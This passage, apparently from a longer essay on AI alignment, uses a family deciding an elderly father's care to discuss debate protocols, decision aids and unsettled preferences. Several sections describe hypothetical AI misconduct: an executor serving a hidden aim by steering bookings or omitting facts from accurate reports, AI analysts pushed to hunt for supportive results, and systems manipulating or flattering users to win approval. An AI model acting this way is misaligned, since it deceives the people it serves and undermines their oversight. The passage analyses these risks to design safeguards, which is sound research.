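The argument from inductive risk is a deeper objection to separating facts from values. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

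Two judges could agree completely about the evidence and still give opposite answers to a factual question because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that somebody will reach the father quickly if he falls at night, and a judge must answer yes or no. A mistaken yes could leave him on the floor for hours, while a mistaken no could make him lose his home needlessly. A judge who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should say yes. A judge who thinks the mistaken yes is nine times as bad should say no, because the expected harm of answering yes is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for answering no.

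Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. This is good advice for debate, and it can change the outcome. Suppose home's safety score is 5 if help comes quickly at night and 2 if it does not:

| What the judge reports | Home's safety score | Home wins if independence gets more than |
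|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 5 | 44% of the weight |
| "80 per cent likely" | 4.4 on average | 48% |
| "No" | 2 | 58% |

A daughter who gives independence 46 per cent of the weight would choose home if she were told only "yes", but the facility if she were given the more accurate report. Averaging the scores in this example still assumes that she is neutral about risk.

Bowman's judges state a level of confidence, but they do not quite follow Jeffrey's advice. A judge who thinks a claim 80 per cent likely, yet finds the case for it incomplete, is supposed to report 50 per cent. This rule protects people from confident errors but misses some truths. Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, explains that research scientists also try hardest to avoid accepting false claims, whereas public health agencies worry more about missing a real danger.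 The daughter would want to know if there was fairly good but incomplete evidence that one of the father's medicines makes him dizzy. She could not tell from a report of 50 per cent whether the evidence was evenly balanced or just incomplete.

Rudner had anticipated the reply about probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports 80 per cent still has to accept that 80 per cent is the right figure. Heather Douglas later added that value judgements come in well before the final report, for example when pathologists decide whether a borderline growth in a laboratory rat counts as a tumour. Their decision trades the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a poison.

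Cranor finds such judgements throughout the assessment of chemicals that may cause cancer. The same data on deaths can make a study positive or negative, depending on the level of statistical significance the researchers require. Researchers must also decide how to weigh positive studies against negative ones. Opposing scientists might agree only on the number of tumours in each group of animals, and perhaps not even on that. Scientists could leave every policy judgement out of their report, but then few people except specialists would understand it. Cranor accepts that facts and values can be separated in many other disputes.

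The father's history of falls raises the same problem on a small scale. Suppose he fell to the floor twice last year and caught himself on the furniture six times. A debater who counts only the two falls to the floor will make home look safer than one who counts all eight incidents. The judge can report both figures here, but a dispute may involve hundreds of decisions about what to count, too many to report each one both ways. The debaters should therefore say which decisions would change the result.

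### Words that describe and evaluate

The daughter will probably ask whether her father would be safe at home, or whether leaving him alone at night would be neglect, rather than asking about significance levels. Philosophers call words such as "neglect", "cruel" and "brave" thick concepts, because they both describe and evaluate.

One view is that people can split such a word in two. "Neglect" would then mean leaving a dependent person without certain kinds of care, plus disapproval, and debaters could argue about the first part alone. Hilary Putnam denied that this works in general. To apply "cruel" to a new case, he argued, a person has to understand the evaluative point of view behind the word, so no neutral description picks out exactly the same acts. The father might be alone for ten hours a night because he asked to be, and have an alarm, or he might be alone for just as long, frightened,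 without anyone having asked what he wants. Someone who did not understand what children owe their parents would struggle to say why only the second case looks like neglect. Putnam objected to treating the distinction between facts and values as a sharp division into which every statement must fit, not to drawing it at all.

Debaters can often replace a word that mixes fact and value with something measurable. "Safe" could become "less than a 5 per cent chance of a broken hip within a year", which the judge could settle like any other forecast. But somebody has to choose the 5 per cent, and a bad substitute can hide that choice. If the executor tells the daughter that a debate judge found her father's home "safe", she may think she has learnt a fact when she has also adopted someone else's view of acceptable risk.

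*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a more practical difficulty with training a model on people's judgements. If developers ask people which of two statements is "better", good answers will include both plain facts, such as "rain falls from clouds", and value judgements, such as "rain is good for plants", so the model learns facts and values from the same labels. Irving and Askell would ideally use books and the internet only as information about the world, and learn what is good from human answers. But those books are full of words like "neglect", so a model that learns from them what happens to old people will also pick up the writers' opinions about how old people should be treated. A model that stands in for the judge may therefore bring values to a debate that its developers meant to be purely factual.

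Applying a value also takes factual skill. Irving and Askell give the example of a rule that refers to gender. Researchers found that several commercial systems had an error rate of 1 per cent on white men but failed to recognise black women up to 34 per cent of the time. Even if the people who wrote such a rule agreed on it, the system would still treat the two groups differently.

### How far to separate them

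The objections do not affect all of the daughter's questions equally:

| Her question | What a debate can report | What she still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone come at night? | Who would come, how fast and how reliably | Very little |
| How often would he fall at home? | Estimates with and without near-misses | Which incidents matter |
| Would he be safe there? | His chances of various injuries | How much risk is acceptable |
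| Would leaving him alone at night be neglect? | His hours alone, his wishes, the help he could call | What she owes him |

Mazur's experience suggests a practical test. Before the debate, a person who favours home and a person who favours the facility could try to agree on what evidence would answer a question. If they can, the judge's values will probably not affect the answer much, even if the philosophers are right that some value judgement remains in it. For example, the brother and the daughter could easily agree that a signed offer from an agency would show someone will come at night. If they cannot agree, the debaters can report the result under each side's definition, which at least shows how much the definition matters.

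Partial separation is therefore worth attempting, but the daughter should know which definitions and standards of evidence went into the threshold she receives. Suppose an agency answers alarms at night, and the daughter takes independence to mean that her father makes his own decisions, while her brother takes it to mean managing without help. Her threshold is then 44 per cent and his is 80 per cent. Another debate about night carers will not bring them much closer, so they would do better to ask their father which kind of independence he wants.

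## Presenting considerations and leaving the choice to the principal

The daughter cannot learn from a break-even weight what her father's independence would consist of, such as who would visit him and when he would eat. Debaters could tell her, but a debater rewarded for a verdict for home has an incentive to leave out anything in favour of the facility. A developer could remove that incentive by not asking for a verdict. The debaters would instead compete to supply considerations that matter to the daughter, and she would then choose.

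*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* contains part of this idea. Irving and Askell suspect that people may answer less accurately when asked simply whether they prefer A or B than when asked which they prefer in light of a particular argument. Their judge can also declare a tie. But their debaters still defend rival answers, whereas the procedure described here still rewards useful information but has no winning answer. Some of its other steps come from decision research and the science court, but the scoring rule and the repeated choice don't come from any of these sources.

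### From the question to the choice

Suppose Alice and Bob no longer argue for one plan each. The procedure has six steps:

1. Before either debater contributes anything, the daughter lists everything that she thinks matters to the decision.
2. Alice and Bob each submit two considerations in favour of each plan, of at most 40 words apiece, without seeing the other's. Each consideration has to state something that the plan would bring about and whom it would affect.
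3. Each debater can challenge the other's considerations.
4. The daughter reads the considerations that survive, next to her own list, and can ask about any of them. Nobody recommends a plan.
5. She picks up to two new considerations for each plan, the ones that matter most to her. Then she chooses home, the facility or "undecided".
6. Two weeks later, she reads the same page with the plans in the opposite order and chooses again.

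The daughter's own list is unlikely to be complete. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list what would matter to them in choosing a business school, then to tick the relevant objectives on a list of 28. The 62 students who completed the task correctly had listed 7.4 objectives on average. They ticked 13.6, of which 7.6 were missing from their own lists. For 71 per cent of them, the missing objectives included at least one of the five they ranked highest. Bond and colleagues quote Benjamin Franklin's remark from 1772 that difficult cases are difficult chiefly because the reasons for and against are "not present to the mind at the same time".

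Some students may have ticked an objective only because they saw it in print. The daughter might start to care about something because a debater mentioned it. Writing her own list first doesn't prevent this, but it lets her see later which of her reasons came from the debaters.

The challenges in step 3 resemble those in the science court, where each side would accept or dispute the other's statements. If Bob writes that the father's friends could not visit him in the facility, Alice can call this false, and an ordinary factual debate can settle it. If Bob has left out something important, such as a direct bus from the father's street, Alice can have it added. She can also describe the same fact differently. "Someone would check on him every night" and "a carer would open his bedroom door every night" might describe the same routine. The daughter would read one version the first time and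 the other two weeks later.

The daughter can ask questions because an uncorrected misunderstanding led to the wrong verdict in an informal debate about theoretical computer science. Irving and Askell report that even the layperson who was present misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest debater. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Two debates are weak evidence, but a daughter who thought "supervised" meant "locked in" could easily misread a whole page.

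The system records her original list, every consideration the debaters submitted, the reasons for removing any, the order and wording she saw first, her picks, and both of her choices. If the two choices differ, it records her as undecided. A developer who trains a model on this record should treat it as evidence that she chose home after reading these considerations, not as evidence that home is better.

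### What the debaters earn

Let *a* be the number of the daughter's picks that Alice submitted, and *b* the number that Bob submitted. A pick that both submitted counts for both. Alice receives *a* − *b* points and Bob receives *b* − *a*. Suppose the daughter picks four considerations, two submitted by Alice alone, one by Bob alone and one by both. Then *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, so Alice receives 1 point and Bob receives −1, whichever plan the daughter then chooses.

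This rule gives both debaters a reason to disclose the best points on each side. Suppose they can predict which true considerations would matter most to the daughter. If Alice submits the top two for each plan, the daughter picks all four, and Bob can at best tie by submitting the same four. If Alice leaves out the strongest point for the facility and Bob includes it, she loses. In a debate about which plan is better, she might have won by leaving it out.

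The limit on picks also matters, because if the daughter could tick everything relevant, as the business students could, a debater might do well with minor points that nearly everyone ticks. Even with the limit, the rule rewards debaters for raising points she thinks matter when she reads the page, and she could be wrong about what matters.

### Evidence from patient decision aids

Patient decision aids resemble the page the daughter would read. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* describes them as pamphlets, videos or web-based resources that state a decision, set out the options with their benefits and harms, and help people think about which features matter most to them. They supplement a consultation with a clinician.

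The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 people and 71 decisions. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

| Outcome | People with a decision aid, compared with usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
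| Choice that matches their informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Decisional conflict from feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Decisional conflict from being unclear about their values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |

If 40 of every 100 patients made a matching choice with usual care, for example, about 70 would do so with a decision aid. Only 21 of the 209 trials measured this, and Cochrane is only moderately confident in the result. The reviewers found a high risk of bias on at least one point in 34 of the 209 trials. The review's search ended in March 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. According to the publication NZ Doctor, none of the studies measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences.

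The benefits can also be smaller in particular groups. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* pooled eight studies and found that total decisional conflict fell by about 3 points out of 100. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* found only one study that measured whether choices matched people's values. Choices matched values for 94.2 per cent of people with the aid and 92.7 per cent of the comparison group, whose high rate left little room for improvement.

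The benefit may come more from information than from help with values. In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) reviewed trials of exercises that make people work out what matters to them, for example by ranking features of the options or dividing a fixed number of points among them. These exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with people's values by 4 percentage points, and decisional conflict by 0.2 standard deviations. The most successful method was multicriteria decision analysis, in which people rate how much each feature matters and a model calculates which option best fits their ratings. Its advantage may be partly circular, because people learn which option fits the ratings they have just given.

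A match between values and choices is also weaker evidence than it seems if the aid helped to form the values. Suppose 100 daughters read a page that opens with falls, and 90 of them decide that safety matters most and choose the facility. Another 100 read a page that opens with the father's kitchen, and 90 of them decide that independence matters most and choose home. The match is 90 per cent in both groups, and the daughters in both may feel clear about their values, so researchers would discover the problem only by comparing the groups.

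### A building code for preferences

If the daughter forms her preference while she reads, the page has no existing preference to uncover. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring such a preference to architecture rather than archaeology, because it builds something instead of uncovering what is already there. They propose a "building code", guidelines for reducing faults in the construction. They warn, in a passage that Bond and colleagues quote, that people may solve the wrong problem by considering options or objectives that they would not find most critical on reflection. The daughter's first list and the debaters' additions are meant to reduce that danger.

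Payne and colleagues also argue that the code has to suit the measurement's purpose, which may be design or prediction. A company that wants to predict what shoppers will buy might reproduce the hurried conditions of a shop, including the distortions they cause. The daughter needs a preference that she can act on and live with, so she should have time and a complete page. Even a model that perfectly predicted her hurried answers would be a poor guide to where her father should live.

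*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a first attempt to put the building code into practice, with two managers of oyster habitats. They learned the method and tried it on a familiar decision before applying it to the real one. The procedure was meant to counter the tendency Slovic described, in which people choose whatever is better on the most important attribute, and the managers' final weights appeared to be free of it. Two people are far too few to show that the method works in general, but the practice round would be easy to copy. For example, the daughter could use such a page to choose a holiday before using one for her real decision.

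She also has to convey her preferences to the executor. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways for people to convey their preferences to an AI system: writing a prompt and making choices from which the system could infer them. Two choices could predict a person's preferences as well as her prompt did. Choices had the largest advantage among people who showed more Allais-type behaviour, a pattern of choosing between gambles that conflicts with expected utility theory. Participants often picked the less accurate method, so the daughter may not know which is more accurate for her.

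These results support asking her to choose between concrete arrangements, such as two visits a day with an alarm or four without one. But even if her choices predict her later ones, they may still reflect how the executor asked. They may also overweight the most important attribute, so the executor should check them against the considerations she picked.

### Power over the page

Whoever chooses which considerations to present can still sway the decision without making a recommendation. Suppose each plan has five considerations in its favour, which would move the daughter towards it by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If she heard all ten, the plans would tie at 15 points each. A page with the two strongest considerations for home and the two weakest for the facility would favour home by 9 to 3, even though it gave both plans equal space.

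Competition offers some protection, because Bob can earn points by supplying strong considerations that Alice left out. This doesn't help if both are copies of a model that has overlooked the same consideration. The daughter, her father and his other children should therefore be able to add considerations. They should also be able to add plans, since a page that lists only home and the facility leaves out a three-month trial at home.

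The order in which the considerations are presented can also influence the choice, just as speaking second was an advantage in the moral debates that Carro and colleagues ran. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, the researchers showed their model judge the arguments in both orders. If the daughter is shown both orders, she will remember the first, unlike the model, and may repeat her choice just to be consistent. Even without memory, someone who chose between the two plans at random would give the same answer twice half the time. So a changed answer is stronger evidence that she is undecided than a repeated answer is that she has decided.

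The page also has to be short. A capable system could probably produce hundreds of true considerations, and the daughter would have trouble weighing even 30. Eight considerations of 40 words each come to 320 words, only slightly more than the average reply from the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. But a shorter page leaves more out, so the choice of what to include has more influence on her decision. She could start with the short page and, if she wanted, open a longer list that included the considerations the debaters had successfully challenged.

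### Rewarding what persuades

Counting which considerations the daughter picks is a safer way to measure what mattered than checking which ones changed her choice, because she can pick a consideration that leaves her choice unchanged. Measuring changes to her choice would reward debaters for swaying her, as a verdict does, and a debater could gain by raising whatever upset her most. Still, a vivid account of her father lying on the floor all night will probably attract more picks than a plain estimate of the same risk.

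A third AI system could restate every consideration in plain language before the daughter sees it, so that debaters gain less from dramatic writing. Irving and Askell suggest testing whether people judge better when debaters may make only calm, factual statements, but they add that people might judge worse under that rule. A flat description of a broken hip might lead her to underestimate how bad it would be, so the restatement should keep the details that show its seriousness.

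The developer could also reward the debaters based on the picks she makes at the second reading, when any initial shock has had time to fade. Neither change would stop a debater from choosing true considerations that play on her guilt. The rules could bar debaters from predicting how guilty she will feel, but still let her put guilt on her own list if she thinks it should count. Tests for manipulation would still be necessary, because a debater can appeal to guilt without using the word.

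### How well the remedies are supported

The evidence for these remedies varies, and much of it comes from experiments with a different purpose:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showing both orders | A plan gains from its position | Carro and colleagues did this with a model as judge, not with people |
| Equal space | One side wins by volume | AI persuaders did no better than coached debaters when limited to human length and speed |
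| A waiting period | An argument has a strong but temporary effect | Most of the effect of AI persuasion on political views had faded after five to ten months |
| A second choice under the other wording | The description determines the choice | Encouraging people to consider other descriptions did not reduce framing effects, even among philosophers |
| An "undecided" option | A forced answer looks like a preference | Preference reversals persisted when people could say that they were indifferent |

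The waiting period in step 6 is probably too short to undo persuasion. In the experiment where chatbots argued from rules or from consequences, much of the effect on people's moral judgements remained after two weeks. But a family whose father has just fallen may not be able to wait months.

The discouraging result about wording matters less here because the second choice is meant only to reveal a framing effect, not to remove it. People who are unaware that their preference depends on how the question is framed have no reason to choose "undecided", so the procedure also records the daughter as undecided when her two choices conflict.

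Researchers could test the whole procedure by giving similar people versions of the page in which the order, wording and selection of considerations are each varied at random. If 60 per cent chose home after one selection and 30 per cent after another, the selection determined the choice for at least 30 per cent of them. They could repeat the test with the remedies in place to see whether the gap narrowed, and they wouldn't need to know which plan was right for anyone.

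### A principal who defers anyway

The daughter may read the whole page and then ask the system what it would do. Decision aids seem to make this less common. In 21 trials, Stacey and colleagues found that people with an aid were 28 per cent less likely to leave the decision to their clinician. The system could also encourage her to decide for herself by withholding its opinion until she has recorded a choice, so that its view does not become her starting point.

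She may still have good reasons to hand over the decision. She might be exhausted, or find both plans acceptable and prefer not to pick. The record should therefore distinguish "undecided" from "you decide", because only the second gives the executor permission to choose for her. If the executor then chooses the facility, a model trained on the record should not learn that she preferred the facility.

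## What an executor should do when the preference is unsettled

A page of considerations suits one large decision. But once the daughter has chosen home, or told the executor to choose for her, the plan still contains thousands of smaller choices, too many to cover on a page.

### Tradeoffs inside a plan

Suppose her father stays at home and carers visit four times a day, which makes 1,460 visits a year. For each visit, the executor has to decide who comes, when they come and what to report afterwards. Most of this is logistics, but some of it trades one good against another:

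| Choice | Options | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Which carer? | One familiar person with little training, or a rotating team of nurses | Company against skill |
| Which risks to report to the daughter? | Every stumble, or only falls that hurt him | Early warning against his privacy and her sleep |
| How much to tell the father? | The doctor's full forecast, or only what he asks about | Knowing what is coming against being spared the fear of it |

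Nobody has asked the daughter these questions, and two debaters might not raise them either. A debater who expects to win by arguing about the budget has no reason to mention the reporting rule.

The social-science agent that Li and colleagues describe is in a similar position, because its brief leaves many decisions open. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) measured how much such decisions can matter. They gave AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but let them clean the data, select variables and choose a statistical method. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Of 29 human teams that had earlier tested it on the same data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not.

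The AI analysts made nearly 5,000 attempts across three datasets. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each attempt and rejected about a third. Results still varied among the attempts that passed. On a question about television news and political views, the effect was positive in some attempts and negative in others.

The instructions also influenced the conclusions. Some analysts were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were explicitly encouraged to hunt for a result that supported it. The second group supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset. The auditor caught much of the abuse by rejecting 57 per cent of that group's attempts, but the instructions still affected the conclusions among the attempts that passed. An opposing debater might have caught more than the single auditor did, but a debater has no error to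 expose when a choice is one of several defensible ones.

The same method could help find the tradeoffs in a care plan. The executor could draw up 100 plans under instructions that stress different values, then compare them. If all 100 include handrails but only half include a sensor on the front door, it should probably ask about the sensor. A checklist written in advance would miss more tradeoffs. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), when Bertran and colleagues sorted their analysts' decisions into fixed categories, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit any of them, and one decision outside the categories changed a conclusion. Comparing plans can also miss tradeoffs, since all 100 could include something the daughter does not agree with.

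### Choices that a debate leaves free

If a debate over the care plan finds no flaw, the opponent could not make any objection that the judge accepted. Many plans could pass that test. Suppose two agencies are equally good by every standard the judge applies. An executor with an aim of its own could send every booking to one of them for a year, and a debate over any single booking would find no flaw.

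*Unexploitable search* (Hilton, Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. In its example, researchers ask an AI system which experiments to run. The system could give sound advice each time but systematically fail to mention what the researchers have overlooked. An executor could likewise send the daughter accurate weekly reports about falls and never mention that her father has stopped seeing his friends. The problem arises even if no single choice can do much harm, because the system benefits from the pattern across many choices.

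Hilton and colleagues propose removing the pattern with a game:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some possible outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output without knowing the test.
3. If the test does not label her output evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and that the test does not label evil.

If Alice always booked with the second agency, Bob could label that agency's bookings evil and offer an equally good booking with the first. Her best defence is to choose unpredictably. If computing power is unlimited and every output is either acceptable or not, the only equilibrium is for her to choose each acceptable output equally often. The chance of 40 bookings all going to the agency she secretly favoured would then be about one in a trillion.

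The safety guarantee is much weaker than that figure suggests. It is only that at least half of Alice's outputs are harmless, assuming, roughly, that every harmful output has a harmless counterpart that scores about as well. Hilton and colleagues say they do not know how well the game works under realistic limits on computing power, and they leave experiments to later work.

Choosing at random is a good approach when the daughter is indifferent, as she may be between the agencies, but it would be a bad way to handle the tradeoffs in the table. If the executor tossed a coin each week to decide whether to tell her father his test results, it could not use the decision to serve a hidden aim, but he would hear some results and not others for no reason. Two options can score equally because they are interchangeable, or because the score leaves out the value on which they differ. The executor has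 to determine which is the case before it randomises.

### Asking the principal

Asking the daughter about every choice would defeat the purpose of having an executor. At three choices per visit, she would get 4,380 questions a year. Answering them at two minutes each would take 146 hours, and she would probably start approving suggestions without reading them. If the executor asks about only a few choices, it decides which ones, so it can keep the others from her.

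She could answer more efficiently by setting rules. "Tell my father whatever the doctor says about his health, unless he has said that he doesn't want to know" might cover hundreds of cases. But rules like this work poorly in cases she didn't foresee, such as a test result that suggests dementia. The wording problems also remain on a smaller scale, since she might answer a question about "keeping me informed" differently from one about "reporting on Dad".

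She may also be the wrong person to ask. What her father hears about his own health is primarily his decision, and an executor that treats her as the only principal would make that decision without consulting him.

### What every candidate preference accepts

The executor could avoid some questions by acting only where every preference that the daughter might plausibly settle on would approve. Suppose it scores some actions against leaving things as they are, which counts as zero:

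| Action | If independence matters most | If safety matters most | If he wants nothing in the house to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit handrails and brighter lights | +2 | +4 | −1 |
| Have a carer look in at night | −2 | +3 | 0 |
| Move him to the facility | −6 | +6 | −8 |

If the candidates are only independence and safety, the executor can fit the handrails without asking anyone. This is an advantage because many useful actions are like that. But if the executor also considers the third preference, no action in the table passes, and one unlikely preference can block an action that would help under all the others. As with the different ways of reflecting, somebody has to decide which candidates are reasonable enough to count.

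The policy also doesn't account for how much good a rejected option would do. It would rule out the night-time visits because of a small loss of independence, even if they were very likely to save the father's life.

### Keeping options open

If the executor cannot find an action that suits every preference, it can look for one that the family can undo. The three-month trial at home qualifies as long as the father's name stays on the facility's waiting list.

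Buhl and colleagues build something similar into their safety case, which covers only low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage before developers retrain the system. If ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions before retraining, then ρk has to be small compared with everything at stake. Suppose a badly timed visit loses at most 1 point, the daughter reviews the plan every 50 decisions, and the year as a whole is worth 10,000 points. The executor can safely experiment with visiting times, because it can lose at most 50 points between reviews. But selling the house by mistake might lose 5,000 points at once.

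This is a useful way to sort decisions, but ρ is itself a value judgement. People have not agreed how many points to deduct for telling an old man a frightening forecast, which he cannot forget if the daughter changes her mind.

Flexibility also has drawbacks. The family may have to pay to hold a room, and the father may not bother to make friends with his carers if he expects to move in three months. Moving from home to the facility is easier than moving back, so a strict policy of keeping options open will usually favour home, whatever the daughter's priorities. Staying at home can also close off options, because the father may no longer be able to live there if he breaks a hip.

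### Waiting

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argue that doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. An AI system facing a decision that might be catastrophic can delay while people gather more information. The exception is when a decision can't wait, as when a driver whose brakes fail doesn't know whether to swerve left or right around an obstacle but has to pick one at once. Otherwise, they think inaction may not be the best choice but is hopefully safe, and it matches what would happen without a powerful AI system.

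Holding off seems right for drastic actions that nobody needs urgently. If the executor is unsure whether to sell the house, it should not sell it. The case for holding off is weaker when the executor already runs part of someone's life. Without the system, the daughter would have phoned the agencies herself. Because she has delegated the job, she may not notice that nobody is doing it, so an idle executor can leave her father worse off than no executor at all.

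Delaying can also amount to choosing between the values in dispute. If living at home means one more fall a year, waiting six months at home means half an extra fall on average. If he is already in the facility, waiting six months there means six months without his kitchen. Suppose the hospital wants to discharge him on Friday and the facility will hold a place until Monday. If the executor waits until Tuesday, it has turned down the facility. The daughter may welcome the extra time to think, but she should know beforehand what will happen if she takes it.

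### Acting on predicted approval

Developers could instead train a model to predict whether the daughter would approve of each action, much as Irving and colleagues propose predicting a judge's verdicts. The executor would then take the action with the highest predicted approval. This policy handles thousands of choices without interrupting her, and it works well for tastes she already has, such as wanting the same carer on Sundays.

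The model predicts her approval even when her preference is unsettled. If she would probably approve of whichever carer the executor picked, a predicted approval of 91 per cent for one and 90 per cent for the other is very weak evidence of what she wants, yet the executor chooses based on that difference. Her approval also depends on what she hears. An executor that stops reporting stumbles may get higher approval because she worries less, and over time it may change how much she cares about safety.

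### Actions that change the preferences behind the verdict

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this feedback mathematically. A person's cognitive state, θ, includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores the system's actions, and each action can change both the world and θ. If one policy is best under the reward function of every state she could reach, the system should follow it. If there is no such policy, somebody has to decide which state's reward function counts.

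In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man who does not want to see them. The first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives every later exposure +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so the system has gained by changing him.

Most people would call that manipulation. But the scores could be the same if the executor took the father to a lunch club that he hated on the first day and enjoyed ever after, so a formula based only on the scores cannot distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues observe that people's intuitions about whether the influence was acceptable can change when the story changes but the mathematics does not.

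### Which preferences should judge

Suppose the executor's reports make the daughter steadily more afraid of falls, so that she favours home at first and the facility by the end. Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria for judging what a system like this has done.

Judging each action by the daughter's preferences at that moment means maximising the sum of R_θt, where θt is her state at time t. This rewards frightening her if that makes her easier to please, even though it seems respectful to let the person living through each moment score it. Carroll and colleagues prove that this kind of incentive exists in a simple model with two possible states, where moving to the second is irreversible. If the best average score available after the move is higher than any available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the move. They argue that recommender systems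 trained to maximise clicks over time are close to this criterion.

A criterion that uses only a person's final preferences ignores every objection she had along the way, so it permits any influence that ends in her approval. Her later preferences might still seem wiser, because people often see more clearly in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human comparisons resembles this criterion. People compare responses after reading them, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. Using predicted approval has the same fault if the model predicts what she will say afterwards.

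Using her initial preferences appears to remove the executor's motive for changing her. But if she first believed that her father hated company, the executor would keep cancelling the lunch club after she had learnt otherwise. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and they imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging the unhealthy thoughts its user endorsed on the first day. Acting on someone's initial preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. A system that followed his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one while he was miserable.

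The other five criteria run into related trouble:

| What the system aims for | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The best outcome by the preferences she would have had if the system had done nothing | It gives up on helping her to improve on them, and it would still make the poet miserable |
| The best outcome by her preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | It may permit almost nothing, since most help has some effect on what people want |
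| The best immediate result, ignoring the future | It permits influence that pays at once, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| The best outcome by one privileged set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it may still change her |
| An outcome no worse than inaction by any preferences she could reach | When those preferences conflict, inaction may be the only policy that passes |

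Carroll and colleagues proposed the last criterion themselves. It resembles the test that the handrails passed at first and has the same weakness. It also needs a definition of inaction. If an executor already runs four visits a day, doing nothing could mean letting them continue or cancelling them all. Carroll and colleagues accept that this baseline is hard to specify in practice.

Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which prove that each criterion can fail but don't show how often it would. On the other hand, their analysis assumes that the system knows all of the person's possible preferences and how its actions would change them, and a real executor would know much less. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without first settling on a theory of which preferences count.

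### Rules agreed beforehand

The daughter could set the executor's reporting rule before it has anything to report. For example, it could tell her about every fall on the day it happens, and once a month send the number of stumbles and a list of the people her father has seen. The executor could not then vary its reports to frighten or soothe her, just as a friend would probably not decide what to tell her by asking which report would please her most. The rule would still influence her, but she would have chosen it herself, knowing the alternatives.

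For the remaining choices, the executor could combine the policies according to what is at stake:

- If the options are interchangeable under every plausible preference, it picks at random and keeps a record.
- If one option is at least as good under all of them, it takes that one.
- If the options involve a tradeoff that the family can easily reverse, it tries one and tells her what it gave up.
- If the result would be hard to reverse, it asks, and says what will happen while she thinks.

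Even rules she chose herself can conflict with what she wants later. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant refuses, it puts her earlier wish above her current one, but if it obeys, the first instruction was pointless. The daughter could make changes to the reporting rule take effect only after a week, so that the rule doesn't change because of one bad night. That would protect her from a passing fear, but it would also delay a change she had good reason to make.

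Some decisions can't be delayed even an hour. If a woman's father falls at three in the morning, says he is fine and refuses an ambulance, the executor has to decide whether to call one anyway, which means choosing between his safety and his autonomy. He and his daughter could agree in advance on what the executor should do, while he is well enough to say what he wants.
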